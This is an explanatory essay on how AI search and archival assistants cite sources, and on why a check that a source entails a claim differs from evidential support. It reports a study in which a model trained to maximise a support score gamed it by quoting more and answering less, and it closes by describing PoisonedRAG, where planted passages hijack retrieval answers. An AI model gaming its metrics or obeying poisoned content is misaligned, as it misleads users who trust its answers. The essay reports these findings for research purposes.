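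It found no adequate support for 11.0 per cent of the claims. In most of these cases (7.0 per cent of all claims), no collected page mentioned the point. For example, a summary said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, but no cited page named that seller. A cited page contradicted another 2.7 per cent of claims. One summary described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while its source described a flight around the Moon without entering orbit. For the remaining 1.4 per cent, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

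The true rate could be lower, because Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from social media and video sites, and weather pages had changed by the time they saved them. If the social media and video pages supported every doubtful claim they might bear on, the rate would fall to about 5.3 per cent. The rate could also be higher, because the researchers counted a claim as supported when a page backed it only loosely. One such claim gave the expected finishing time of the 2026 Oscars, which the sources did not report but which could reasonably be guessed from the previous year's finishing time and the ceremony's usual length.

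Human raters confirmed 98 of 100 sampled verdicts, and in the other two the model had been too lenient. This agreement is strong, but the sample included only 20 verdicts of each kind, and the raters worked from references the model had already matched to the claim.

Xu and colleagues also scored the credibility of the cited websites and found that it was largely independent of whether the claims had support. Summaries could misreport reputable pages and accurately repeat doubtful ones, so better sources would not fix unsupported claims, and a better entailment check would not detect unreliable sources.

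Systems that do more research have done worse on tests of this kind. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested deep research agents, programs in which a language model runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. It gave 130 research questions to agents built on 14 models and checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For each of the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent of pages were relevant, but the share of citations that passed the factual test ranged from 39 per cent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who clicked a link and skimmed the page would miss most of the failures.

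Citations failed the factual test more often when models searched more. Onweller and colleagues varied the limit on tool calls (single uses of a tool such as web search) for two of the models. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed the test fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. More than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls. The links kept working and the pages stayed relevant.

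Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models confuse facts when they have to combine too many pages. This is plausible, but their method may exaggerate the effect. They compared each sentence with each cited page separately, so a sentence that correctly combined facts from two pages could fail against both. ALCE's recall measure would combine the pages and pass the sentence. Longer research probably produces more such sentences. A language model made the factual judgments. People reviewed 50 to 100 of them to calibrate it, but the researchers do not report how often the people agreed with the model.

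In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced where errors begin in deep research systems. These systems often divide the work among several agents, each a language model with its own task. Searchers extract or summarise web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's output with the material that agent had received. They sorted mistakes into four types: the agent invented something, relied on material that had no citation, left out the citation, or gave too few citations to cover the sentence.

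They applied this to three open-source systems, whose final reports had citation recall of 58.7, 28.5 and 7.1 per cent. In the best, Nvidia's AI-Q, extracts from single pages were wrong only 3.8 per cent of the time, while the researcher made mistakes in 70.8 per cent of its sentences. Yet the orchestrator introduced 84.7 per cent of the errors in the final report, because much of the researcher's faulty work never reached it. Nearly a third of the final errors were inventions. Most of the rest were citation failures, in which the system had found support but the citation did not lead to it.

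Some errors passed through every stage. In one pattern, a searcher made up a claim, and the researcher and then the orchestrator repeated it. An entailment check on either of the later steps would have passed, because both agents accurately reported what they had received.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two fixes for AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator page extracts instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. Each raised citation recall from 64.5 to nearly 70 per cent on 50 questions, which is encouraging but uncertain because the standard errors were around 4 points. Their automatic method also agreed with the human verdict on only 76 per cent of 50 test sentences, so the exact recall figures are somewhat uncertain.

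The three studies can't be used to rank Google's summaries against research agents, because the same answer could get a different score in each. Xu and colleagues let any collected page support a claim, Onweller and colleagues required a single page to support it, and Hirsch and colleagues considered all the citations on a sentence together. For archives, the findings about agents are most relevant where a general assistant does the searching, as with Riksarkivet's connection. The Parliament's and Luxembourg's systems pass the retrieved passages straight to the model that writes the answer, so there are fewer steps at which a claim could change.

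### Works that do not exist

In the failures above, the cited document usually exists, and the problem is how the system uses it. A language model can also cite a work that nobody wrote. Searching a catalogue can often show whether a document exists, but someone or something has to read it to tell whether it supports a claim.

Early chatbots often invented references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts a study by Walters and Wilder, who asked two OpenAI models for short literature reviews and looked up all 636 references by hand. They found that 55 per cent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 per cent of GPT-4's were fabricated. Many of the fabricated references combined a real author's name with a made-up title, which makes them hard to spot.

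Web search has reduced the problem but not ended it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that between 5 and 18 per cent of the web addresses cited by ten models and agents did not work. To separate invented addresses from pages that had disappeared, the researchers looked for each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages. Between 3 and 13 per cent of all the addresses had no record there and had probably never existed. Rao and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, but they could be too high, because a real page that the Wayback Machine never saved would count as invented.

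In a larger test across 32 fields, the share of web addresses that failed ranged from 5.4 per cent in business to 11.4 per cent in theology, and classical studies was also among the worst. Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool for checking addresses while writing, and the share of dead links fell below 1 per cent for all three. These results don't show whether the pages that load support the sentences that cite them.

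Invented references have also entered the scholarly record. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who found that about one in 2,828 biomedical papers contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, and about one in 277 in early 2026. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that 78.8 per cent of non-existent citations in manuscripts submitted to arXiv, a large preprint server, pass moderation.

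An archival assistant can avoid invented references simply by having the program copy each one from the label stored with the passage, instead of letting the model write it. The Luxembourg chatbot's list of articles should therefore contain real articles, but whether they support the answer is a harder problem.

### How often scholars misreport their sources

People make this second kind of error too. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 statements in the medical literature with the works they cited, and estimated that 16.9 per cent of the statements misreported the source. About half of these were major errors, such as a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome that cited works that never mentioned the condition. A typical minor error was to report "42 abscesses in 40 patients"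 as 42 patients. The rate has not improved since such studies began in the 1980s.

This 16.9 per cent and Google's 11.0 per cent measure different things, so they don't show that the machine is more careful. Xu and colleagues counted small claims, many of them about sport and entertainment, and accepted support from any page they had collected. The medical reviewers usually checked one statement against one cited work. Their results also varied so much that Baethge and Jergas would expect a new study to find anything from 5 to 46 per cent. The review does show that a perfect score is not a realistic standard for a human author, at least in medicine.

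Many of the medical studies also counted secondary quotations as errors. In these, an author cites a review article for a finding that the review took from an earlier paper. Baethge and Jergas put them at 5.3 per cent. An entailment check would pass most of them, because the review does state the finding, even if it misreports the earlier paper.

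## Whether the cited document was the reason for the claim

An author who takes a finding from a review article but cites the original paper may still describe that paper correctly, and readers who follow the reference will then find support for the claim. But the citation implies that the author read the paper, when the claim came from the review. A document can therefore support a sentence without being the reason the writer wrote it. An entailment check tests only whether the document supports the sentence.

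### Having a source and relying on it

Suppose a historian finds the harbour master's letter quoted in a modern book about the port and writes a footnote to the letter alone. Readers cannot tell that the quotation came from the book, which may have miscopied it. Style guides discourage such footnotes. UWA Library's *Citations Taken From Secondary Sources* gives the current Chicago rule that "authors are expected to have examined the works they cite". If the original is unavailable, the footnote must list both works, joined by "quoted in". The genealogist Elizabeth Shown Mills, in *Citing the Source of a Source*, reverses the order, listing the source the researcher used before the original. For an archival text that has passed through several books, The Chicago Manual of Style's *Citation, Documentation of Sources* advises writers to give the chain of transmission, since every intermediary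 takes readers further from the evidence.

Philosophers discuss the same difference in terms of the basing relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, this relation holds between a reason and a belief if and only if the reason is one for which the person holds the belief. In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye describes two students, Anna and Barry, who have both done exceptionally well in a course. Anna bases her belief that she will get an A on her results, while Barry bases his on his hope that he will get one. Their evidence is the same, yet Anna's belief seems better.

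Most accounts of basing a belief on a reason require the reason to cause the belief, but a belief can also have causes it isn't based on. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man sees Sylvia, gets flustered, spills his tea and scalds his leg. Seeing Sylvia helped cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his evidence for that belief. Similarly, a passage in a prompt could make a machine's answer longer or more formal without supplying any of its claims.

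We can apply this distinction to language models without deciding whether they have beliefs, by asking whether the content of the cited document helped produce the sentence.

### Writing first and citing afterwards

A claim in a machine-written answer can come from the passages in the prompt or from what the model learned in training, which researchers call its parametric memory. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked "What is the capital of Germany?", answers "Berlin" and cites a passage that names Berlin as the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the passage, or it may have produced the answer from memory and then attached a matching passage, but the reader sees the same answer and citation in both cases.

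Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement. For the citation to be faithful, the system must also have retrieved the document, and the document must have causally affected the statement. They use the term "post-rationalization" for answering from memory and finding a citation afterwards. Some systems are designed to do this, writing the whole answer before they search for passages to cite. Others write citations along with the answer, which makes faithful citation possible but doesn't guarantee it. They think a model that answers from memory should cite itself or give no citation.

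To look for post-rationalization, the researchers took short phrases from answers by Command R+, a model built for retrieval-augmented generation, added them to passages that the model had not cited for those phrases, and ran the questions again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 12 per cent of the time if the passage was random, and 57 per cent if it was relevant but previously uncited. The higher figure measures how often one model cited passages that the researchers had altered, not how often ordinary citations are post-rationalized. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) nevertheless repeats it as the share of citations in current systems that models attach afterwards, and the original abstract gives the same impression.

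Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added the comparison it lacked. They subtracted the rate at which the model cites the passage when nobody has planted anything:

attributable rate = P(cites passage | words planted) − P(cites passage | no words planted)

Subtracting the rate without planting matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. Without planted words, these passages appeared in the answer 100 per cent of the time, because the researchers had chosen passages that it already cited. With planted words, they appeared somewhere in the new answer 79 to 90 per cent of the time, so planting did not raise the rate. For relevant but uncited passages, the rate attributable to planting was 14.0 per cent on one set of Wikipedia questions, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent on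 two others, and 2.9 per cent on questions about web pages. Other developers had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and these agents did no better.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article was still in the prompt.

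Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one in seven citations on Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, which is more than their test can show. The model may have taken the answer from the Ledger article both times and put the wrong citation number beside it. They also acknowledge that, once the matching words are in a passage, citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. The test does show that a few matching words can change which passage the model cites without changing its answer.

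van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a possible reason inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied selected internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to write the opening bracket of a citation. Replacing the values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. The values at the point where the model had just written its answer mattered less than expected. Van Dort and Heuss infer that citing relies heavily on matching names and can run in parallel with answering.

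This evidence comes from one model and very simple questions. If larger models work similarly, the problem is a particular concern for archives, because people in historical records often share names, as the two Gustave Simons did in Luxembourg. A model probably relies on memory more for claims about the Maastricht Treaty than for claims about a minor warehouse fire, which is unlikely to appear in its training data.

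### Changing or removing the passage

Changing what a passage states can show whether an answer depends on it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, chose questions that a model already answered without any document. If the model answers "Paris" both with and without a passage naming Paris, we can't tell whether the passage had any effect. If the passage names Rome instead, the model has to follow either the passage or its memory.

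On 120 such questions, Llama-3.1-8B followed the altered passage 75 times, kept its original answer 37 times and gave some other answer 8 times. On another dataset, it followed the passage 94 per cent of the time. A model's reliance on documents can therefore vary a great deal with the material, so a developer can't apply a figure measured on one dataset to all others.

Yu and colleagues also compared the model's internal states when the passage agreed with its memory and when the two conflicted. On the 112 questions with a clear choice, the size of the difference predicted which answer the model would give in a conflict, with an AUROC of 0.960. They point out that this doesn't identify where the original answer came from when passage and memory agreed, which is the usual situation when a citation passes an entailment check.

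A removal test deletes the passage instead of changing it. *The Deterministic Horizon* defines a score for document d and claim c:

CAS(d, c) = Pr(c | d present) − Pr(c | d removed)

A score near 1 means that the model makes the claim only when the document is there. A score near 0 can mean that the document made no difference, or that the same fact appears elsewhere. Suppose an assistant has the harbour master's letter, the *Gazette* and the *Courier*, and gives the tar store as the origin of the fire with a probability of 0.95. Without the letter, the probability might be 0.94, because both newspapers still name the tar store. The letter's score would be 0.01. Without any of the three documents, the probability might fall to 0.05, so the three together would score 0.90, even though no single one was necessary.

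Philosophers call this overdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a table with four corner legs and a centre leg. The table stays up if the centre leg is removed, even though that leg could hold it up alone.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this misleads researchers who work with long documents. In one survey report, the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections (92 per cent) appears in a chart and a sentence on page 7 and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. The benchmark they studied lists only the chart on page 7. In an independent sample from that benchmark, 19.5 per cent of questions had at least one unlisted copy of a fact the answer needed. A language model did the annotation, and a human review suggested that it had missed some copies.

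The researchers then took questions that four models had answered correctly, covered the recognised location, and in a separate run covered every location they had found:

| Model | Questions | Still correct, recognised location covered | Still correct, all known locations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
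| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Covering only the recognised location would have missed the model's dependence on the fact for 41 to 56 per cent of the answers. The samples are small, but covering random lines of the same area changed far fewer answers. Some answers did not change even after the full removal because the researchers had missed a place where the figure was still visible.

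Removing every copy of a fact tests whether the answer depends on that fact. It doesn't show which copy the model used, as Yuan and colleagues state explicitly. In the warehouse case, no pattern of removals could prove that the sentence about the tar store came from the letter, as its citation implies, rather than from the *Gazette*.

### Copied and composed sentences

A simpler clue to a sentence's origin is its wording. A sentence that repeats long runs of words from a retrieved passage very probably came from that passage. When the model writes a sentence in its own words, the sentence's origin and support are both less certain.

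In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) had four models answer questions from four collections and automatically checked whether each sentence was supported. They counted a sentence as copied if at least half its words were in runs of five or more words that exactly matched the passages. On average, the check flagged composed sentences as unsupported 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, depending on the collection. For Qwen3.5-9B, it flagged 15.3 per cent of composed sentences and 4.2 per cent of copied ones on one collection of factual questions, and 23.9 and 3.0 per cent on questions that call for longer explanations.

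Among 131,087 sentences from an existing dataset, RAGTruth, people had marked errors in 12.2 per cent of the composed sentences and 1.9 per cent of the copied ones. The difference is therefore not just the result of a checker favouring sentences that look like the source. The faulty sentences did not necessarily come from memory, since a model can also misread a passage or combine two passages wrongly.

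An assistant can therefore raise its support score by quoting more. If s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and composed sentences that pass the check, and ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, the share of all sentences that pass is

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

For the Qwen model on factual questions, s_a is 0.847 and s_c is 0.958. Raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.8 would increase the score from about 87 to 94 per cent without making any composed sentence more reliable. When Pham and colleagues trained this model to maximise the score, the share of copied words rose from 38.8 to 72.8 per cent, and the average answer fell from 74 words to 14. The score reached 98.9 per cent, but the answers contained fewer of the correct facts.

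They had more success when they rewarded the model only for supported sentences that it had composed itself and that added something to the question. Across their tests, the median result was a 38 per cent lower error rate in composed sentences and 46 per cent more supported ones. In historical answers, composed sentences should be scored separately, because comparing a letter with a burial register usually requires a sentence that neither document contains.

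### A reader who can check

It's reasonable to object that someone who opens the document doesn't need to know how the model arrived at the claim. If the harbour master's letter names the tar store, it supports the claim whether the model read the letter, remembered the answer or guessed.

A case that the philosopher Keith Lehrer invented in 1971 supports the objection. A lawyer believes that his client is innocent of a murder because tarot-like cards told him so. He then finds a complicated argument for the client's innocence and recognises that it is sound, but only his faith in the cards makes him believe the conclusion. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge, while Alvin Goldman thought that a belief based only on the cards was unjustified. Either way, a juror who follows the argument can ignore the cards. Similarly, the US Office of Research Integrity sees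 no real harm in an author crediting a well-known discovery to a paper they haven't read, if readers aren't misled into thinking that the author knows the paper thoroughly.

The objection is right about support for the juror and for a reader who has checked the letter. But many readers of archival answers can't check. They may not read the language or the handwriting, or know enough about the period to interpret what they find. Van Dort and Heuss make this point about people who use AI as their main source of information and lack the expertise to assess the documents. Such readers take the citation as a sign that the answer came from examining the record. If the system wrote the answer first and then only looked for a passage with matching names, they have less reason to trust the answer than the citation suggests.

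The origin of a claim also matters to whoever has to correct it. Suppose text-recognition software misread the letter, and the fire actually began in the bar store, where the port kept iron. If the assistant's sentence came from the faulty transcription, correcting the transcription should correct future answers. If it came from the model's memory, or from an agent that invented it earlier, the archive could correct the transcription and still get the same wrong answer.

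The problem is clearest when a document is withdrawn. In *Epistemic basing relation*, Bondy (2017) describes a dispositional account of basing, on which a belief is based on a reason roughly if the person would revise or abandon the belief on losing that reason. If the archive discovers that the 1890 copy of the letter is a fabrication and removes it, an assistant that relied on the letter should change its answer or find other evidence. An assistant that wrote from memory may repeat the claim and cite whatever else matches.

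The archive would also want to find answers that people have already saved or published. Searching for citations of the letter would turn up sentences that cite the letter but weren't based on it, and would miss any that the model took from the letter but credited to the *Gazette*.

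## How evidential support differs from entailment

Suppose an assistant copies the sentence "No lives were lost" from the harbour master's letter and cites the letter for it. The letter contains the claim and was the reason the assistant made it, but the three labourers in the burial register may still have died in the fire. To decide whether they did, a historian has to judge how strong the evidence in the letter is, and a match between the letter and the sentence doesn't show that.

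### Making a claim more probable

Evidential support is the relation between evidence and a claim when the evidence makes the claim more probable. Evidence E supports a claim H if

P(H | E) > P(H)

Here P(H) is the probability of the claim before we consider the evidence, called the prior, and P(H | E) is its probability once we have the evidence. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the support is. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

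LR = P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

A likelihood ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 makes no difference. In *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (1982), Schum and Martin used the ratio to measure the force of courtroom evidence. This measure fits the American rule they quote, which defines evidence as relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable.

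Bayes' theorem shows how to combine the ratio with the prior. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. In this form the theorem is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × LR

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the calculation with J. Doe, a randomly chosen American alive on 1 January 2000. About 2.4 million of the 275 million died that year, so the prior probability that Doe died is 0.0087. We then learn that Doe was at least 75. People of that age made up 57 per cent of those who died and 5.6 per cent of those who survived, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 10. Multiplying the odds by 10 raises the probability that Doe died to 0.082.

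Doe's age is strong evidence of death, but Doe probably survived. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had separate terms for these two facts. Logins explains in *Is an increase in probability always an increase in evidential support?* that Carnap distinguished the firmness of a hypothesis, which is how probable it is on the evidence, from the increase in firmness that new evidence brings. A citation usually concerns the increase, because it shows what one document contributes. A writer who flatly states "Three labourers died in the fire" is making a claim about firmness, and so needs to consider everything else that is known.

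Peter Achinstein, a philosopher of science, argues that a fact can raise the probability of a claim without being evidence for it. In one of his examples, John holds 100 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery and Bill holds one. Before the draw, somebody destroys every ticket except theirs. Bill's chance of winning rises from 1/1,000 to 1/101, almost ten times what it was. Achinstein thinks it absurd to call this evidence that Bill will win, since John holds the other 100 remaining tickets. In his view, evidence for a claim has to be a good reason to believe it, and nothing can be a good reason to believe each of two incompatible claims.

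Many philosophers reply that "evidence" can mean either something that makes a claim firmer or something that makes it firm. On this view, the destruction of the tickets makes the claim that Bill won firmer without making it firm, and Achinstein's example seems odd only because we confuse the two senses. His principle about incompatible claims is also open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) describes a patient whose infection antibiotics fail to cure. The failure counts against bacteria as the cause and so gives some support to each of several rival viral diagnoses. As a compromise, Logins suggests that Achinstein may be right about what counts as evidence that a claim is true, but that raising a claim's probability still makes it better supported than it was.

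In archival work, evidence justifies an unqualified statement only if it raises the statement's probability and leaves it high. Suppose a gatekeeper's list shows that only 101 of a port's 1,000 workers were on the quay when a fire began. If one of the workers started it and each was equally likely to have done so, the list raises the probability for every person on it from 1/1,000 to 1/101. The list would help a historian, but nobody should cite it for the sentence "Thomas Reed started the fire", even if Reed is on it, because the probability is still low.

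Raising probability is also too weak a test for sentences that make more than one claim. The harbour master's letter makes it more probable that the fire began in the tar store. It therefore also raises the probability of the sentence "The fire began in the tar store and the mayor owned a horse", though it has no bearing on the horse. An entailment check correctly fails that sentence. Anyone who measures support with likelihood ratios has to split the sentence first and calculate a ratio for each claim.

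### From words to assertion to fact

Philosophers have long treated entailment as a kind of support. In *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, Hempel (1945) required any theory of confirmation to hold that an observation report confirms every sentence it entails. He added that confirmation has to cover more than entailment, because scientists accept general laws that no finite set of observations entails. In terms of probability, entailment is the limiting case of support, because if E entails H, then P(H | E) = 1, the highest possible value.

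Under Hempel's condition, a claim that passes an entailment check seems to have the strongest support possible, but it is only as secure as the observation report that entails it, and investigators may later withdraw that report. Hempel divides the test of a hypothesis into three phases. Investigators first make observations and accept reports of the results. They then compare the hypothesis with the accepted reports, which is the only purely logical phase. Finally, they accept the hypothesis, reject it or wait for more evidence.

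An entailment check carries out the comparison and leaves out the acceptance. With the harbour master's letter, what a reader can observe is the first of these three statements:

1. The surviving text contains the words "no lives were lost".
2. The harbour master asserted that no lives were lost.
3. No lives were lost.

The first statement does not entail the second, because the copyist of 1890 could have altered the letter or made it up. The second does not entail the third, because the harbour master could have been mistaken or lying. The check matches the words in the first statement to the claim in the third, but this links the two only if the text is assumed to be true. Under the looser definition of entailment that developers use, the reader still assumes that the text is correct.

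Schum and Martin insist on the same distinction in court, between a witness's testimony that the defendant was at the scene and the defendant's presence there. They say that failing to separate the two caused "no end of difficulties" in earlier studies of witnesses. In a passage that opens a chapter of *Inferring and Explaining*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman divides the step from assertion to fact into two inferences. We first infer that a speaker testifies as he does because he believes what he says, rather than because he has something to gain or has misspoken. We then infer that he believes it because he witnessed it, rather than because his memory deceived him.

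A passed check still helps a reader judge whether the claim is true. If a text strictly entails a claim, the claim is at least as probable as the text. A reader who gives the letter's account a probability of 0.9 has to give "No lives were lost" at least 0.9. But the check doesn't make the letter's account more credible or show how credible it is. The classifier's score doesn't show this either, because a forged letter with the same wording would get the same score.

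Each step between the event and the surviving text can weaken the evidence, and the effect can be large. Take an unusually candid official who would report no deaths with a probability of 0.95 if nobody had died and 0.05 if somebody had. If we had the original letter, its likelihood ratio would be 0.95/0.05, or 19. Suppose that we have only a copy, and that the copy would contain the statement with a probability of 0.98 if the original had it and 0.10 if it didn't. If copying errors don't depend on whether anyone died, the probabilities of finding the words in the copy are:

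- if nobody died: 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.936
- if somebody died: 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.144

The ratio falls from 19 to 6.5. The same copy is better evidence for what the official wrote, with a ratio of 9.8 (0.98/0.10), but an entailment check would pass both claims.

### The letter and the register

The harbour master in the warehouse case may have concealed any deaths to protect the port's reputation, or he may not yet have heard about them. Suppose the surviving letter would report no deaths with a probability of 0.95 if nobody died and 0.6 if the labourers died, taking into account everything that happened between the event and the copy. The likelihood ratio for "No lives were lost" is then 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6. If the prior probability was 0.8, the letter raises it only to 0.86, even though the sentence passes the check.

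A text that matches a claim can even count against it. Officials don't always mention that nobody died, and one might do so mainly to quash rumours. If the letter would contain the denial with probability 0.3 when nobody had died and 0.6 when somebody had, the likelihood ratio would be 0.5, so reading the denial should make us less confident that everyone survived. The check would still pass the sentence, because the wording is the same.

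The register, by contrast, supports a claim that it does not entail. "Three labourers died in the fire" fails the entailment check because the register mentions no fire. Suppose that if three labourers did die in the fire, the probability that the register would contain three such entries, with those dates and that place of death, is 0.6. It might lack them because the families buried the men elsewhere or the clerk described the deaths differently. If no labourers died in the fire, the entries would need another explanation, such as a second accident at the quay in the same few days, so suppose their probability is then 0.02. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.02, or 30. A prior probability of 0.2 is odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 30 gives odds of 7.5, or a probability of about 0.88.

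The letter shows that entailment is not sufficient for strong support, and the register shows that it is not necessary. On these figures, the register is far more useful to a historian than the letter, even though only the letter passes the entailment test.

A historian would use both documents. If we assume for simplicity that either three labourers died in the fire or nobody did, the letter's ratio for the deaths is 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63. If the documents are also independent given what happened, we can multiply the ratios, which gives odds of 0.25 × 30 × 0.63, or about 4.7. The letter contradicts the claim outright, but it lowers the probability that the labourers died in the fire only from about 0.88 to about 0.83.

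All of these probabilities are invented, and the result depends heavily on some of them. The table shows how the result changes with the prior, or with the probability of finding the burial entries if no labourers died in the fire, while the other figures stay the same.

| Prior | Entries if no labourers died in the fire | Register's ratio | After the register | After both documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
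| 0.2 | 0.02 | 30 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 30 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 30 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

If fatal accidents at the quay were common, the register would be weak evidence about the fire. The harbour master's candour also matters. Suppose the original prior and the figures for the register stay the same, but the probability that the harbour master would deny real deaths in the letter is only 0.1. The final probability of the claim would then fall from 0.83 to 0.44, making it slightly improbable, even though the wording of both documents is unchanged.

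### How information travels from the past

A historian can replace some of these guesses with counts. If the burial register covers 50 comparable fortnights without a fire, and one of them contains three accidental deaths at the quay, then 0.02 is a reasonable estimate. Comparing the harbour master's other letters with the register might show how often he left out deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Bayes' theorem points to an advantage of such frequencies: people who disagree about the prior can still agree on the likelihood ratio. Readers who disagree about how common deaths in warehouse fires are can still accept that the register multiplies the odds by 30.

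None of this information is in the letter or the register entries that the assistant cites. It comes from knowledge of how clerks recorded burials and how officials reported accidents. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker bases his general account of how we know the past on this kind of knowledge. According to Tucker (2004), historical research as a scientific discipline is an effort to explain the evidence of past events. Historians can observe only what survives. To infer the event from it, they need theories about how information travels over time, and they use the same theories to recognise which surviving things are evidence.

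In a later overview, Tucker (2020), in *Philosophy of Historiography*, argues that most basic sources of historical knowledge are testimony, meaning what people have told each other in speech or writing. Historians can assess how reliable one testimony is, or trace several testimonies back to their origins. To assess reliability they use theories, for example that reports by officials and diary entries written at the time are more reliable than memoirs, because memory has had less time to distort them and the writer had no motive to deceive. The harbour master wrote his letter two days after the fire, so his memory had little time to distort it. The theory is less useful for judging his motives, because an official writing at once may already have a reputation to protect.

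Tucker also thinks that Bayesian probability best explains what historians do, though he admits that they don't calculate probabilities. In his account, they judge a document's fidelity, or how well it preserves information about the event, partly by comparing it with other evidence, and they exclude documents that fall below some threshold. A reviewer of Tucker's 2004 book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews is willing to suppose that the Bayesian reasoning is tacit and that rough orders of magnitude may be enough.

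The difference between a threshold and a calculation can matter, though. A historian who discards the letter as unreliable gets 0.88 for the deaths instead of 0.83, which is a small change. But five independent documents with a ratio of 1.6 each would together multiply the odds by about 10, and a historian who discarded each one as too weak would lose quite strong evidence.

The reviewer objects more strongly to other parts of the theory. Tucker separates historical knowledge, which evidence can settle, from interpretation, which he attributes to values. The reviewer thinks this division is too sharp and that Tucker neglects how writing books and articles helps historians reach their conclusions. The reviewer also defends the idea that history is a craft learned through long apprenticeship, and doubts that philosophers understand it better than historians do.

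These objections have more force for some claims than for others. Tucker's account works well for the claim that three labourers died in a fire, which concerns one event and a few records. It works less well for claims about how Kennedy's assassination affected the Cold War, which somebody asked about in the American demonstration. No one can list the records we should expect if the effect was large and compare them with those we should expect if it was small, at least not without first deciding what counts as an effect. A likelihood ratio for such a claim would give a false impression of precision. Even if the reviewer is right, background knowledge is still needed, because a historian who learned to read port records through apprenticeship also brings something to the letter that its text doesn't supply.

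### The modest reading of a passed check

A developer could fairly reply that this asks too much of a citation check, which tests whether a claim matches its source. Someone else can judge the quality of the source, which Rashkin and colleagues likewise excluded from AIS. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, treats the truth of a claim and its support in the cited evidence as separable questions. There is a good case for answering them one at a time, because a historian deciding whether to trust the harbour master first needs to know that the letter contains what the assistant attributes to it.

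The checks also find real mistakes. The survey mentions a 2023 audit in which Liu and colleagues found that cited sources fully supported only about half of the sentences that generative search engines wrote. In an example from *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), a machine-written sentence described a Taylor series, a way of writing a mathematical function, as a finite sum. The citation failed because the cited page, though on the right subject, defined the series as an infinite sum, a difference that a hurried reader could easily have missed.

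Another advantage is that a developer can repeat a check on thousands of sentences at low cost. The same paper compared eight language models as judges of 624 pairs of claims and citations and found no statistically distinguishable difference between them on factual support. However, the labels came from a panel of six language models, not from people. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that language-model judges can contradict their own earlier verdicts and that different judges set different thresholds for support. A majority vote doesn't solve this, because it isn't based on an independent standard of correctness.

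Entailment checks can also catch a claim that an assistant made up and attached to a real document, but they can't detect claims made up in the document itself, because a citation to those would be accurate. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes an attack called PoisonedRAG, in which Zou and colleagues added a few specially written passages to a collection and changed a system's answers with a success rate of roughly 90 per cent.

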